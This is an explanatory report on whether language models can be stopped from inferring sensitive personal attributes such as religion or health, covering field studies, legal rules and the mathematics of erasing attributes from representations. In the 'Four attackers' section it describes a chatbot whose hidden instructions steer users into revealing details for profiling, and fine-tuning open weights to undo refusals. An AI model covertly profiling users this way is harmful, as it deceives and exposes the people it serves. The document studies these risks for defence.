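# Can a trained model be prevented from inferring sensitive personal attributes?

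## What it means to stop a model inferring an attribute

Attribute inference means working out a fact about a person from data that does not state it. Most of the concern is about sensitive attributes such as health, religion or sexual orientation, which the law often protects and whose disclosure can harm the person. People have always made such guesses about one another, but machine-learning models let them do it with little effort, for anyone who leaves behind text, photographs, or records of purchases or clicks.

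An invented post on a forum about office life reads: "Week three of fasting till sunset and they've booked the team lunch for noon again. Bradford traffic isn't helping my mood. Anyway, I'm out from one on Friday, same as every Friday." The post never mentions religion, but a current language model will very probably answer "Muslim" if asked for the author's likely religion, and give reasons. A daylight fast that lasts for weeks fits Ramadan, Bradford has a large Muslim population, and early Friday afternoon is the time of congregational prayer.

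A rough calculation with made-up figures shows how the clues combine. Suppose 6% of adults in the country are Muslim, but 30% of adults in the author's city. Knowing the city raises the odds that the author is Muslim from about 1:16 to 3:7. Suppose also that Muslims are 40 times as likely as other people to mention fasting until sunset for weeks, and 5 times as likely to leave work every Friday at one. If the clues are independent, the odds become 3/7 × 40 × 5, or about 86:1, which is a probability of 99%. Without the city, the probability is still 93%. Without the fast, it is 68%. No single deletion brings it back down to 6%. A language model does not do this calculation explicitly, but the associations it learns in training have much the same effect.

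The guess can also be wrong, since the author may be fasting to keep a spouse company. A wrong guess can do as much harm as a correct one, and experiments that count only correct guesses leave out this harm.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a comment about a nasty intersection where the writer always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". The model answered Melbourne, because drivers there are known for that manoeuvre. The study covered eight attributes (age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, location and place of birth), but not religion.

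A model can also produce a personal fact without inferring anything. If the post said "I'm Muslim", the model would only have to read it. If a web page in the training data said so about a named person, the model might repeat it from memory. Staab and colleagues distinguish memorisation, which can expose only what was in the training data, from inference, which works on any text that anyone supplies, including a post a stranger wrote this morning. So deleting a person's records from the training data may stop a model repeating them, but it doesn't protect the author in Bradford. To make the hook turn inference, GPT-4 needed a fact about Melbourne that any driving guide contains. That fact isn't private, and a model without it would know less about Melbourne. Much of the drawback of prevention is this loss of ordinary knowledge.

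Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, describe the same split as a difference in the model's role. The model is a data-store when it repeats training data, an inference engine when it deduces an attribute, and a search engine when it looks up a published fact. They used GPT-4.1 to classify 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Leakage of training data accounted for 48.4% of the papers and attribute inference for 5.8%. Most of the inference papers before 2024 dealt with a model's internal numbers, and only later ones dealt with language models that read ordinary text. Security researchers have long used "attribute inference attack" for a different case, in which an attacker who knows part of a person's training record uses the model to fill in the missing field. Mireshghallah and Li classify that attack as training-data leakage. By contrast, a model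 could infer attributes from the Bradford post even if its writer had never appeared in any training data.

### Three meanings of "prevented"

Suppose a company announces that its model no longer infers religion. The claim could mean any of three things.

Stopping a model from inferring an attribute could mean that the model does not state the attribute. But a model that refuses to name the author's religion may still list halal places when asked to suggest a restaurant for the author's farewell dinner. The inference has then shaped the reply, even though the word "Muslim" does not appear in it.

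It could mean that the model does not *use* the attribute. The natural test is to change the attribute and nothing else: take two loan applications, identical except that one applicant volunteers at a mosque and the other at a church, and check whether the score moves. A result of this kind holds for one task at a time. A model whose loan scores stay put may still name the applicant's religion on request. The test also gets awkward when a fact that the model may legitimately use, such as a postcode, correlates with religion, because the postcode can then act as a proxy: applicants of different religions get different scores although the model never works out anyone's religion. (Imputation is a separate step, in which someone fills in a person's missing religion with a guess based on the postcode.)

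It could also mean that nobody can *recover* the attribute from the model or its outputs any better than by guessing. This is the strongest of the three meanings. If a model's internal numbers contain no information about a person's religion, then nothing the model computes from those numbers alone can contain any either, so the model can't state the religion or act on it. But someone may still be able to recover an attribute from a model that never states it, or from one whose loan scores don't depend on it. Even full success covers only one model, because the post is still on the forum and anyone can paste it into a different model.

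Testing for recovery means examining the model's representations. A representation (also called an embedding) is a list of numbers that the model computes for each input or each user. At every layer, a language model computes a new list, often thousands of numbers long, for each fragment of text. A recommender system, which suggests films or products, typically keeps one shorter list per user. Inputs that the model treats alike get similar lists. The Bradford post's list would probably be similar to those of other posts about fasting, although no number in it is labelled "religion".

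To find out whether an attribute is readable from such lists, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the representation as its input. They might collect representations for 5,000 people whose religion they know, fit the probe on 4,000 of them and test it on the other 1,000. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number *h*ᵢ in the representation by a learned weight *w*ᵢ, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and answers "yes" when

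*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b* > 0.

A probe that succeeds on the held-out people shows that the information is present. It does not show that the model makes any use of it. Failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a linear probe can find only what a weighted sum can pick out, and a larger classifier may succeed on the same numbers. (Linear guardedness, a guarantee that several erasure methods aim for, covers linear probes and no others.)

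### Four attackers

How hard an attribute is to recover depends on who the attacker is and what access they have. "Attacker" here means anyone who tries to recover the attribute, whatever their motive.

**An ordinary user** asks in plain words, once or twice, and accepts the answer. A polite refusal is enough to stop this person.

**A determined user** has the same chat window but keeps trying, for example by rephrasing the question, claiming to have written the post, asking for a short story about the author's weekend, or asking which holiday card to send. These attempts can also be automated. Staab and colleagues define an attacker who puts every text into one fixed prompt, sends it to an off-the-shelf model and gets back a list of attributes with values, so profiling a thousand people takes no more thought than profiling one. They also describe an attacker who runs the chatbot. Its public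 task might be to help with travel plans, while hidden instructions tell the model to steer the conversation until the user reveals enough to infer their location. This attacker both seeks the inference and writes the model's instructions, which the user never sees.

**Someone who holds the representations** does not need to query the model, so refusals offer no protection. This attacker could be an analytics team with access to stored user profiles, a contractor, or a thief with a copy of the database. They need only a modest number of people whose attribute is already known, perhaps because they state it openly, to train a probe that they can then run on everyone else.

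**Someone who holds the weights**, the learned numbers that make up the model, can do everything the others can. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model holds its weights. They can also run the model without the provider's filters, read the representation at any layer, and train the model further until it answers questions it used to decline, so a defence against them has to survive retraining.

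A claim of prevention can therefore be checked only if it specifies what "prevention" means and which attacker it covers. Evidence that a model does not state an attribute to an ordinary user is hardly evidence that nobody with the model's weights can recover it.

Developers can intervene at four points. They can rewrite or mask the input before the model processes it (anonymisation). They can transform the model's internal representations so that a probe no longer detects the attribute in them (concept erasure). They can update the weights by training the model further, either to behave as if it had never learned something (unlearning) or to decline certain requests (refusal training). They can also run a separate check that blocks or edits the output (output filtering).

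### How to read the scores

Most experiments report accuracy, the share of people for whom the guess was right. The number means little without a guessing baseline: the accuracy of someone who ignores the data and always names the most common answer. An accuracy of 53% can be close to failure or a strong result, depending on the attribute. A fair way to compare attributes is to ask how much of the distance between the baseline and perfection the model has covered:

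(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

| Attribute (illustrative figures) | Baseline | Accuracy | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two values, split 50/50 | 50% | 53% | 6% |
| Two values, split 60/40 | 60% | 53% | below the baseline |
| City of residence, largest city holds 4% of people | 4% | 53% | 51% |

When an attribute has two equally common values, 53% accuracy is three points better than guessing. In a test on 500 people, that could easily be luck, since chance alone moves the score by about two points either way. In a test on 10,000 people, it would be a real signal, but still almost useless for judging any one person. For city of residence, 53% accuracy is thirteen times the baseline and means the model identifies the right city for more than half the people.

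A single accuracy score for several attributes hides how much they differ in difficulty. In the collection of Reddit profiles that Staab and colleagues built, 311 of the 1,184 labels are for sex, which a random guess gets right about half the time, and 251 are for location, which a random guess almost never gets right.

Accuracy is also misleading when the attribute is rare. If 2% of people have a certain illness, a program that answers "no" for everyone is 98% accurate but detects nobody who has it. For this reason, many studies report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which uses a score for each person instead of a yes or no. AUROC is the chance that a random person with the attribute scores higher than a random person without it. Suppose three people with the illness score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two people without it score 0.5 and 0.2. The person with the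 illness scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 however rare the illness is, and so does answering "no" for everyone.

A high AUROC does not make a guess about an individual reliable. Suppose 100 people in a group of 10,000 have an illness. At a cut-off that catches 80 of them, a score with an AUROC of roughly 0.9 might also flag 15% of the 9,900 healthy people, which is 1,485. About 95% of the people flagged would then be healthy. That may not bother an advertiser, but it may matter a good deal to the people flagged.

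The target for a defence is to reduce a probe's accuracy to the baseline rather than to zero. A probe that is right 20% of the time on an evenly split yes-or-no attribute still reveals the attribute, because an attacker can reverse every answer and be right 80% of the time. Similarly, an AUROC of 0.3 is as informative as one of 0.7.

### Which attributes the law singles out

The usual list of sensitive attributes comes from Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* lists them as health, sex life and sexual orientation, religious or philosophical belief, political opinion, trade union membership, racial or ethnic origin, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Age, gender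 and income are not on the list, though many experiments use them. Inferred data can count. In case C-184/20, in August 2022, the EU Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner amounted to processing sensitive data, because readers could work out the person's sexual orientation from it. The Court's wording, quoted in Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, covers facts that emerge by "deduction or cross-referencing". Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has also banned AI systems that sort individuals by biometric data, such as a face or a voice, to infer their race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover inferring health or sorting people by their social media activity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, so the Bradford post would not trigger it. All three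 rules still stand in late 2026. A leaked draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would have confined Article 9 to data that reveal an attribute directly, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* records that the Commission dropped the idea before publication. Member states agreed their position on the package in October 2026, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should settle its own in February, after which negotiations can start. The separate AI Act amendments that Parliament approved in June kept the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). One pending proposal bears directly on what "prevented" means. Under the Commission's text, a developer who could not remove sensitive data from an AI system without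 disproportionate effort would instead have to keep the data out of its outputs. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* notes that little guidance exists on erasing anything from a trained model.

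## Field studies of what models infer about real people

Staab and colleagues ran the first broad test of whether language models can profile real people from their everyday writing. They sampled 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016 in 381 forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. They had no official record of attributes such as income or place of birth to check against, so they read every profile and recorded what they could infer about the eight attributes, how certain they were, and how hard each inference was. They could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web for the hardest cases. The labelling took about 112 hours.

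Nine models then received the comments without the forum names. GPT-4 was the most accurate. Its first guess matched 85.5% of the 1,066 labels that the researchers were reasonably certain of, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%.

| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4's first guess matched |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
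| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

The researchers could label an attribute only when they found a clue to it. The 1,066 labels that counted are about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for 520 profiles and eight attributes. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader who had found a clue, not how often it could name a random Reddit user's income.

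Some labels also needed little inference. The researchers gave 311 of their original 1,184 labels the lowest difficulty rating, which mostly covers texts that reveal the attribute directly. But GPT-4's accuracy did not depend on these easy labels. For the five attributes whose scores Staab and colleagues break down by difficulty, it matched 85.0% of the easiest labels and 69.2% of the hardest, though there were very few of the hardest. It also correctly inferred many attributes from the text alone when the researchers had needed the forum's name.

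The biggest change from older kinds of profiling was the lower cost. Staab and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 did the work at a hundredth of the cost of human labellers and 240 times as fast. Larger models also did better, with the smallest Llama 2 model scoring 51% and the largest 66%. Much stronger models have come out since, so the 2023 figures are best treated as a lower bound.

The researchers also tested the chatbot with hidden instructions. Testing it on real people would have raised ethical problems, so GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were told not to reveal their age, sex or where they lived. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed 59.2% of these attributes correctly. A simulated user may give away more or less than a real person would, so the result is better evidence that the method can work than of how often it would.

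The study established that models can profile strangers cheaply, but its eight attributes did not include health, religion or sexual orientation.

### Phone data

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) covered the missing attributes and let participants check the answers. They built an app called Priva-See, which imitates what an advertising company could do with the permissions that people routinely grant to apps. They recruited 465 US adults through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. With the access each participant granted, the app uploaded up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, the phone's current location, and up to ten photos. It gave priority to screenshots, photos marked as favourites, and photos in folders with names like "private".

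Two open-weight Llama models drafted inferences from each kind of data separately. A further step selected the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right, and the participant rated them.

Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate, 13.1% as somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% as extremely inaccurate, and had no view either way on the rest. Location was the most common subject (24.7%), followed by activities (17.6%) and finances (17.4%). Of the roughly 2,325 inferences, 8.5% were about medical conditions (198 inferences), 4.5% about religion (104), 2.6% about mental health, 2.4% about politics and 1.4% about sexual orientation (32). These shares depend on which inferences the selection step tended to pick, so they don't show how many people's religion the models could have worked out if asked for it every time.

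Radway and colleagues' main results break accuracy down by the evidence behind a guess, so they don't show whether guesses about religion were better or worse than the rest. Inferences that drew on telephone area codes were accurate 62.3% of the time, those from calendar entries 59.3%, and those from contacts 53.9%. The overall accuracy of 48.8% can't be assumed to hold for religion or sexual orientation, where the true figure could be much higher or lower.

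The published examples show more clearly what a defence would have to stop. The model inferred that one participant had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from the calendar entry "Happy 2 Months on Concerta". As with the hook turn, the inference required only a public fact, in this case that Concerta treats ADHD. Another participant had Grindr, a gay dating app, among their contacts, and the model inferred that they or someone close to them was LGBTQ+. The model also correctly inferred that a participant belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, although it cited only the large number of church members living nearby. Because this is imputation from an address, deleting every contact and calendar entry would not have affected it.

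The wording of the inferences probably inflates the accuracy figure. In 23.9% of cases the claim was about the user "or someone close to them", and several of the published health examples take this form. Almost everyone is close to someone with a medical condition, so a participant can truthfully mark such a claim as accurate even if the model has not identified whose condition it is.

Other inferences were about people who had never installed the app, so asking users for consent would not protect them. For example, the model inferred from a calendar entry for an ultrasound appointment that a participant's sister-in-law was pregnant.

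Radway and colleagues argue that their results understate the risk, because a real company would have more photos, more computing power and better models. That seems right, but the selection step makes the risk look greater. Priva-See could choose its five best guesses for each person, whereas a company that wanted everyone's religion would have to guess even where the evidence was weak. The same problem affects the comparison with commercial data brokers. An earlier field study found that brokers were 24.4% accurate on a fixed pair of attributes, age bracket and gender, whereas Priva-See could choose which attributes to guess.

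Self-ratings can also be wrong. People generally know their own religion, but they can't confirm an illness that no doctor has diagnosed, and some may mark a true but unwelcome inference as wrong. More seriously, the closing survey asked about age, gender, race, education and income, but not religion, sexual orientation or health. It is therefore unknown how many gay or bisexual participants the app missed, or how well blind guessing would have done on these attributes. Priva-See's ratings measure how often the app's guesses were right, but not what share of people with a sensitive attribute a model can find, which also matters for deciding how much there is to block.

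The sample may also leave out the people who matter most here, because about half of those eligible declined to take part, and people with something to hide presumably declined more often. Those who took part scored about as high on a standard privacy-concern questionnaire as participants in earlier studies. This is only mildly reassuring, since people in privacy studies are usually volunteers too.

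### Chat histories

People tell chatbots a great deal about themselves, so a chatbot company may hold sensitive facts without having inferred anything. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the short notes that ChatGPT's memory feature saves about users and draws on in later conversations. Eighty users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested copies of their data under the GDPR and donated them to the study. Sixty-five of them had notes, 2,050 in all, and in 96% of cases the researchers found no request from the user to remember anything.

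Dash and colleagues report that 28% of the notes contained personal data and 7% contained data in the GDPR's special categories, most often health. More than half of the participants (54%) had at least one note containing special-category data. OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT does not save sensitive details such as race, religion or health unless the user asks. The shares are rough because GPT-4o labelled the notes, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on these legal categories. However, labelling errors are very unlikely to account for all of the special-category data found.

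Few of the notes were inferences. GPT-4o, this time in close agreement with the human annotators, rated 77% as stated or paraphrased from what the user had written, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user who asked for bands like Nirvana got the note "User likes Nirvana". If inferred and unsupported notes were as common among the special-category notes as among the rest, the whole collection would contain only about 33 special-category notes of those kinds. Most of the problem is that the system saves what users tell it, and users can find and delete those notes. An inference is harder to remove because the model can make it again in a similar conversation.

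About half of the notes (52%) described the user's state of mind, such as a fear of failure when making career decisions. Most of this falls outside Article 9, but it is close to what psychologists measure as personality, which researchers can study by giving everyone the same test. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, who also took a standard test of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability). The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort people into three levels of each trait. Every participant had a test result whether or not their chats contained a clue, so all of the model's failures were counted, unlike with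 the Reddit profiles.

The results were correspondingly weaker, and accuracy beat random guessing in only some cases. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports a best accuracy of 61%. Agreeableness and emotional stability were easiest to predict, conscientiousness was hard, and longer histories helped. For extraversion, conversations about relationships and personal reflection raised accuracy by 44% relative to the baseline. If the three levels were equally common, that relative gain would raise accuracy from 33% to 48%, a little over a fifth of the way from the baseline to 100%.

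Chatbots infer personality more accurately when they try to draw it out. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) compared ChatGPT's estimates with users' own questionnaire scores. The correlation averaged about 0.44 when the chatbot was instructed to draw out the user's personality, but 0.11 when it acted as an ordinary assistant, which accounts for only about 1% of the variation between people. A current model might extract more from everyday chats than the models in either study did. What a model can infer also depends heavily on who steers the conversation, so testing a defence only on passive logs would not show whether it works when the chatbot seeks personal information.

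### Unwelcome guesses and wrong ones

People do not want every inference about them blocked. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history and shows what a language model could infer from it. Eighteen regular users in the United States rated 215 of these inferences. Each user chose half of the inferences they rated, and the tool added the ones it scored as most sensitive. The users rated 77.2% as accurate and were mostly comfortable with the inferences overall, with an average comfort rating of 4.0 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

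Users were uncomfortable with 15 inferences they rated as accurate and 22 they rated as wrong, which were 9% of the accurate inferences and about 65% of the wrong ones. One of the unwelcome accurate inferences concerned legal records connected with a user's gender identity, and the user called it "a little bit of a violation" given the political climate. Another concerned the direction of a user's unpublished research, which the user did not want anyone to see.

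A sample of eighteen people who know AI well can't settle the matter, but Radway and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger sample. Their participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences and 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. The overall correlation between accuracy and comfort was weak (0.26), and it was weaker still for sexual orientation (0.11, on only 32 inferences). When participants disliked an accurate inference, they said in 65.3% of their explanations that the subject was sensitive or private. The general preference for accurate inferences may well not extend to the attributes that the law singles out.

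Users in Monteiro and colleagues' study were also less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they were surprising, rating their comfort at 1.74, compared with 3.17 for intrusive inferences they had expected. One woman was surprised that the tool had inferred she might be socially isolated, because she had not realised her conversations suggested it. Users like her don't know which details are revealing, so they can't protect themselves by leaving them out.

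Comfort also depended on who would receive the inference. It averaged 3.75 if ChatGPT's provider used the inference to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside tools acted on it. Users tended to be more comfortable with inferences they found useful, so many would apparently be satisfied with a rule limiting sharing and would lose something if the model stopped inferring altogether. But such a rule binds only companies that agree to follow it, so it would not stop an app like Priva-See, which has the data and its own copy of a model. The ratings did not cover employers, insurers or the police, about whom people might feel more strongly.

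Wrong inferences often come from the same reasoning as correct ones. In Radway and colleagues' study, about a third of the errors were about income, typically because the model assumed that a person was as well off as their neighbourhood. The sample made this error more likely, since 28.7% of participants earned under $25,000 a year, against 8.2% of the US population. One participant whose income the model had overestimated wrote, "I am so broke", and worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might believe the estimate, though a few others were pleased to look rich. The model correctly identified the Latter-day Saint from their address, but the same reasoning would mislabel a non-member next door. These errors affect people who differ from those around them, who are often the people most at risk when the inference is about religion or sexual orientation.

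Some mistakes came from treating a user's request as a statement about the user. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool took a detail in it as a fact about the participant. Another had asked about something once, and the tool recorded it as a habit. In Priva-See, photos of a participant's daughter beside a horse led the model to describe the participant as a possible owner or frequent rider. These people needed the model to refrain from guessing, or a way to correct its guesses, since there was no secret for a defence to protect.

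Defences are usually judged by how far they lower the accuracy of a guess, but a defence that succeeds by this measure can still leave people with false records. Suppose a defence works perfectly, but a company still insists on recording a religion for each person. In a mostly Christian town, its most accurate option is to label everyone Christian. The Muslim residents' religion stays private, but all of them are recorded as Christian.

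## What mathematics says about hiding an attribute

A company that records every resident as Christian learns nothing about any resident's religion, because the record is the same for everyone. But most companies need to hold at least one fact about each customer for their work, and that fact may indicate the sensitive attribute.

### What a permitted fact gives away

Imagine a staff canteen that asks 1,000 employees whether they want the halal lunch. The canteen needs the orders but has no business knowing anyone's religion. Half of the employees are Muslim. Of these 500 people, 80% order the halal lunch, and so do 30% of the other 500, who may just like the curry. Call the order *W* (1 for halal, 0 for anything else) and the religion *Z* (1 for Muslim, 0 for anything else). The association between them is

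*b* = P(*W* = 1 given *Z* = 1) − P(*W* = 1 given *Z* = 0) = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

Anyone who sees the orders can use them to guess religion without a model. The AUROC of this guess is the share of pairs of one Muslim and one non-Muslim in which only the Muslim ordered halal, plus half the share in which both made the same choice. The first share is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% and the second is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38%, so the AUROC is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75.

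In general, *W* alone gives an AUROC of up to 1/2 + |*b*|/2. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this limit the imputation ceiling. The sign of *b* doesn't matter, since an attacker can reverse the guess. For example, in a collection of 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, 88% of the images with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. If the hospital shares only the diagnosis, *b* is about 0.77, and a recipient can guess who has had a tube inserted with an AUROC of 0.886. The guess doesn't use the images, so altering them can't lower that figure.

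The distinction between imputation and what a model itself leaks comes from Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* They studied the older kind of attack, which fills in a missing field of someone's training record, and found that access to the model usually added nothing. On Texas hospital records, the best attack that only queried the model guessed patients' ethnicity correctly 74% of the time. Imputation without the model was correct 72% of the time, as was always guessing the most common answer.

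Access to the model helped much more when the attacker knew little about the population. Jayaraman and Evans took the 100 patients that each method rated most likely to be Hispanic. With 5,000 comparable records, imputation was correct for 62 of its 100, and an attack that read the model's internals was correct for 64. With only 50 records, imputation was correct for 24 patients and the attack on the internals for 50. An attacker with few records can learn from the model how *W* and *Z* are related, so the imputation ceiling holds only for attackers who already know this.

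Differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect the model, did not prevent this, because the pattern comes from everybody's records together. This fits a much older result about published statistics. The statistician Tore Dalenius wanted them to teach nobody anything new about an individual, and Cynthia Dwork later proved that no useful release can meet this standard. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) recounts that any informative release can reveal something about an individual when combined with the right outside knowledge. If a survey reports the canteen's 80% and 30%, anyone who knows a colleague's lunch order can better guess their religion, even if the colleague never took part.

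Whether imputation breaches privacy is a separate question. He and colleagues treat it as part of what the permitted use already allows. European law is stricter. In the EU Court of Justice's case about a partner's name, the disclosure was an imputation from that name, which was a very good proxy.

### Leakage beyond the permitted fact

Conditional leakage is what a representation reveals about the attribute among people who share the same permitted fact. In the canteen example, a representation has conditional leakage if it helps distinguish Muslims from non-Muslims among those who ordered halal, or among those who did not. Without conditional leakage, the representation reveals no more about religion than the order does, so no attacker who uses it can exceed the AUROC ceiling of 0.75. An AUROC above that ceiling therefore proves conditional leakage.

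An AUROC below the ceiling doesn't prove the opposite. An extreme case from He and colleagues works like two fair coins. One coin is *W*, the other is *Z*, and the release shows only whether they match. The release alone reveals nothing about *Z*, because a match is equally likely whichever way *Z* lands. But someone who also knows *W* can work out *Z* with certainty. An auditor who tests the release without *W* would pass it.

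Most work on erasure aims for linear guardedness, which is weaker than complete hiding. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues define it in *LEACE* (2023). A representation linearly guards an attribute if no weighted sum of its numbers predicts the attribute with a lower average loss than the best constant guess. The loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The definition covers every convex loss, meaning any loss for which the penalty on the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Examples are squared error and the loss that probes usually minimise in training.

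Belrose and colleagues proved that a probe using a weighted sum of the representation's numbers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average representation is the same for people with the attribute and people without it. If the averages are the same, any weighted sum gives both groups the same average score. Replacing each person's score with their group's average therefore gives everyone the same score, which is a constant guess. Because the loss is convex, this replacement cannot raise the average loss, so the original probe did no better than a constant guess. If the averages differ, a probe can beat a constant guess by giving a suitable small weight to a number whose average differs between the groups.

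Equal averages also mean zero covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. For any number *h* in the representation, and a share *p* of people with the attribute,

Cov(*h*, *Z*) = *p*(1 − *p*) × (average *h* with the attribute − average *h* without it).

Two groups can have the same average score and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0, while half of the other group score −1 and half score +1. Both groups average 0, so the score linearly guards group membership. But a classifier that sorts the scores into "low", "middle" and "high" reveals everyone's group. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell made the general point that an ordinary classifier's labels, when it has three or more to choose from, can reveal an attribute that the representation linearly guards. A language model makes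 this kind of choice, among many thousands of options, each time it picks a word.

### Why hiding overall conflicts with hiding within groups

The canteen could ask for a representation that hides religion from every linear classifier, either across the whole staff or separately among those who ordered halal and those who didn't. He and colleagues proved that no representation can do both if it keeps any linear signal about who ordered halal.

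The proof needs only the law of total covariance, which splits an overall covariance into a part within groups and a part between them. Let *h* be any weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, and let *q* be the share of people with *W* = 1. Write *m*₁ and *m*₀ for the average of *h* among people with *W* = 1 and *W* = 0, *r*₁ and *r*₀ for the share of each group with the attribute, and *c*₁ and *c*₀ for the covariance of *h* and *Z* inside each group. Then

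Cov(*h*, *Z*) = *q* *c*₁ + (1 − *q*) *c*₀ + *q*(1 − *q*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀)(*m*₁ − *m*₀).

Guarding religion overall makes the left side zero, and guarding it within each group makes *c*₁ and *c*₀ zero, so the last term must also be zero. Some people ordered halal and some did not, so *q*(1 − *q*) is above zero. The order and religion are associated, so *r*₁ − *r*₀ is not zero. Therefore *m*₁ = *m*₀, which means the average of *h* is the same whatever people ordered. Since this holds for every weighted sum, the representation linearly guards the lunch order too, and a linear model can no longer help the canteen predict who wants what.

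The conflict arises even in the smallest possible case, where the representation consists of only the two numbers *W* and *Z*. Every weighted sum then has the form *uW* + *vZ*. Its covariance with religion across the whole staff is *p*(1 − *p*)(*ub* + *v*), which is zero only if *v* = −0.5*u*. Guarding religion overall therefore leaves only *W* − 0.5*Z* and its multiples. Within a lunch group *W* never varies, so guarding religion there requires *v* = 0, which leaves only *W* and its multiples. No weighted sum that still carries the order meets both conditions.

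| Employees | Number | *W* | *W* − 0.5*Z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim, ordered halal | 400 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Muslim, did not | 100 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Not Muslim, ordered halal | 150 | 1 | 1 |
| Not Muslim, did not | 350 | 0 | 0 |
| Average among Muslims | | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Average among others | | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last column passes the overall test, and a linear probe trained on it in the usual way learns to give everyone the same score. But among the people who ordered halal, every Muslim has 0.5 and everyone else has 1, so a colleague with the order list can tell which of them are Muslim. A lookup table can identify every Muslim employee without the list, because Muslims and non-Muslims never share a value in the column. The guarantee concerns average loss, not accuracy, so even a crude hand-set rule, "Muslim if above 0.25", correctly classifies 750 of the 1,000 employees. The *W* column fails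 the overall test but reveals only the 0.75 that the orders already reveal.

Passing the overall test also makes the score worse at predicting who wants the halal lunch. The gap between a Muslim who wants it and a non-Muslim who doesn't shrinks from 1 to 0.5, or 1 − *b*, while the gap between a non-Muslim who wants it and a Muslim who doesn't grows from 1 to 1.5. If the scores also had bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUROC would fall from 0.92 to 0.76 for the first kind of pair and rise from 0.92 to 0.98 for the second. There are 140,000 pairs of the first kind and only 15,000 of the second, so the score becomes less accurate overall. It now serves Muslims who want the halal lunch worst. He and colleagues found a comparable loss when they applied the LEACE eraser to the chest X-rays.

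He and colleagues proved the same conflict for stronger erasers, which make the release completely independent of religion, so that even a nonlinear probe can learn nothing about religion from it. Suppose the canteen publishes a list of 300 people who will get the halal lunch, made up of all 150 non-Muslims who ordered it and 150 of the 400 Muslims who did. Half of the people on the list are Muslim, the same share as in the whole staff, so knowing that someone is on the list doesn't help a reader guess their religion. But 250 Muslims don't get the lunch they ordered, and anyone known to have ordered halal who is missing from the list must be Muslim.

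Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Zhao and Gordon proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) that if a representation is independent of group membership, predictions made from it must contain errors whenever the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in the other. In the canteen, a list made from such a representation has to include the same share *t* of Muslims and non-Muslims, although the true shares are 0.8 and 0.3. The two error rates are at least |0.8 − *t*| and |*t* − 0.3|, which add up to at least 0.5. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of half the gap or more, here 25%, as Zhao, Coston and colleagues note in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019). The list of 300 meets the minimum total, but it does so by being wrong about 50% of Muslims and nobody else.

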